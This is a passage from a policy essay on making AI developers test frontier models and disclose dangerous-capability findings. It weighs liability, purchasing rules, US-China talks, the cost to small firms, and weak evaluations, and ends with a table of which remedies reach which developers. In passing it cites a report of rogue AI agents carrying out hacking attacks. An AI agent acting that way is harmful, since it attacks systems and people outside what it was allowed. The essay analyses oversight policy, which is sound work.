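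Like a warranty, such a law would work poorly against a company that can't pay for a catastrophe, and courts couldn't enforce it against one with no assets in the country. Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem, because an insurer would want to see test results before setting a price. More directly, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless it accepts third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The order would not apply to OpenAI's rivals.

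Governments could also refuse to buy any strong model without an independent, published finding on whether it has reached a dangerous-capability threshold. A company would then lose public contracts by staying silent, but not by declaring a threshold reached, as long as its safeguards were adequate. The US government has long required independent security assessments of many cloud services before its agencies use them. A purchasing rule needs no new power over developers and can apply to an open-weight model through the company that hosts it. The main way round it is to have one version tested for the government and sell another to everyone else, so the rule should cover the whole family of models. The rule would not affect developers that don't want government customers.

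### What the talks with China have produced

Chinese developers are the hardest to reach, so an agreement between the US and Chinese governments could matter more than any American law. In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, AFP reported in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

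Bessent afterwards announced a narrower result. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the two presidents agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations. As of early December, neither government appeared to have published a common test or capability threshold.

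The incident channel also has gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which to share. Even a working channel would be used to report accidents and attacks, not findings about what a model could do.

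China could act faster on its own. Its regulators already require a security assessment for many public AI services, and they could add biology and cyber tests that would apply directly to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. If the assessment covered only services, a company could still publish model weights without it. But a Chinese rule on releases of strong open-weight models would do more to equalize incentives than anything the US government can impose on those companies.

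### Costs, capture and weak tests

Small companies fear the cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an argument by Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that conflicting state rules weigh most on smaller businesses. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The current laws mostly avoid burdening small companies by using a revenue cutoff. If public institutes paid for the tests, a small developer could also get a finding without hiring a biosecurity team.

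Open developers have a stronger complaint, since a duty to maintain safeguards may amount to a ban on some open releases. A duty to publish a finding doesn't have this problem, because open developers can submit to a test as easily as anyone. A government might decide that a ban is right for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it should say so openly. Incumbents would gain from such a ban, which is a good reason not to let them write the threshold. Under the accord, the six signatories meet to set standards for their own industry.

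Testing is a harder problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel calls the situation "a mess" and says that evaluations become less accurate as they widen from a single model to groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the loss of control over AI, adds that little can be learned from results beyond the test setting. If everyone adopted one bad test, every finding could be wrong in the same direction. Testers should therefore publish scores and methods alongside their verdicts, and replace a test once most models pass it. Cybersecurity is the natural place to start because its tests are more direct. In biology, a common test would mainly make the uncertainty the same for every company, but that is still fairer than letting each one decide how to interpret its own.

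National borders limit all of these remedies. Once a developer in any country publishes a model's weights, a law can stop companies from hosting the model or governments from buying it, but it can't stop an individual from running a copy at home.

### Which developers does each remedy reach?

| Remedy | Effect on incentives | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Meta | xAI | Chinese open-weight developers |
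|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that enforce a company's own framework | Silence riskier, mostly for companies with precise promises | Yes | Yes | Yes, but little to enforce | Rarely |
| Testing duties triggered by computing power or revenue | Declaring cheaper, since silent companies bear the same duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large groups in principle; hard to enforce |
| Shared threshold definitions | Findings comparable; harder to move a threshold | Yes, if they adopt them | Yes, if it adopts them | Only if it agrees or a law requires it | Only if China agrees |
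| Tests by public institutes | Finding independent | With consent, or under a new law | Open models after release; others with consent | With consent, or under a new law | Yes, after release |
| Embedded evaluators | Finding partly independent | Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms | No specific promise | No specific promise | No |
| White House accord | Silence slightly riskier, if auditors may publish | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
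| Safe harbour for candid findings | Declaring cheaper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little effect |
| Liability for untested releases | Silence and not testing riskier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with assets or business within reach |
| Purchasing rules | Silence costs public contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through companies that host their models |
| US-China dialogue | None yet | No | No | No | Possibly, if it leads to common tests |
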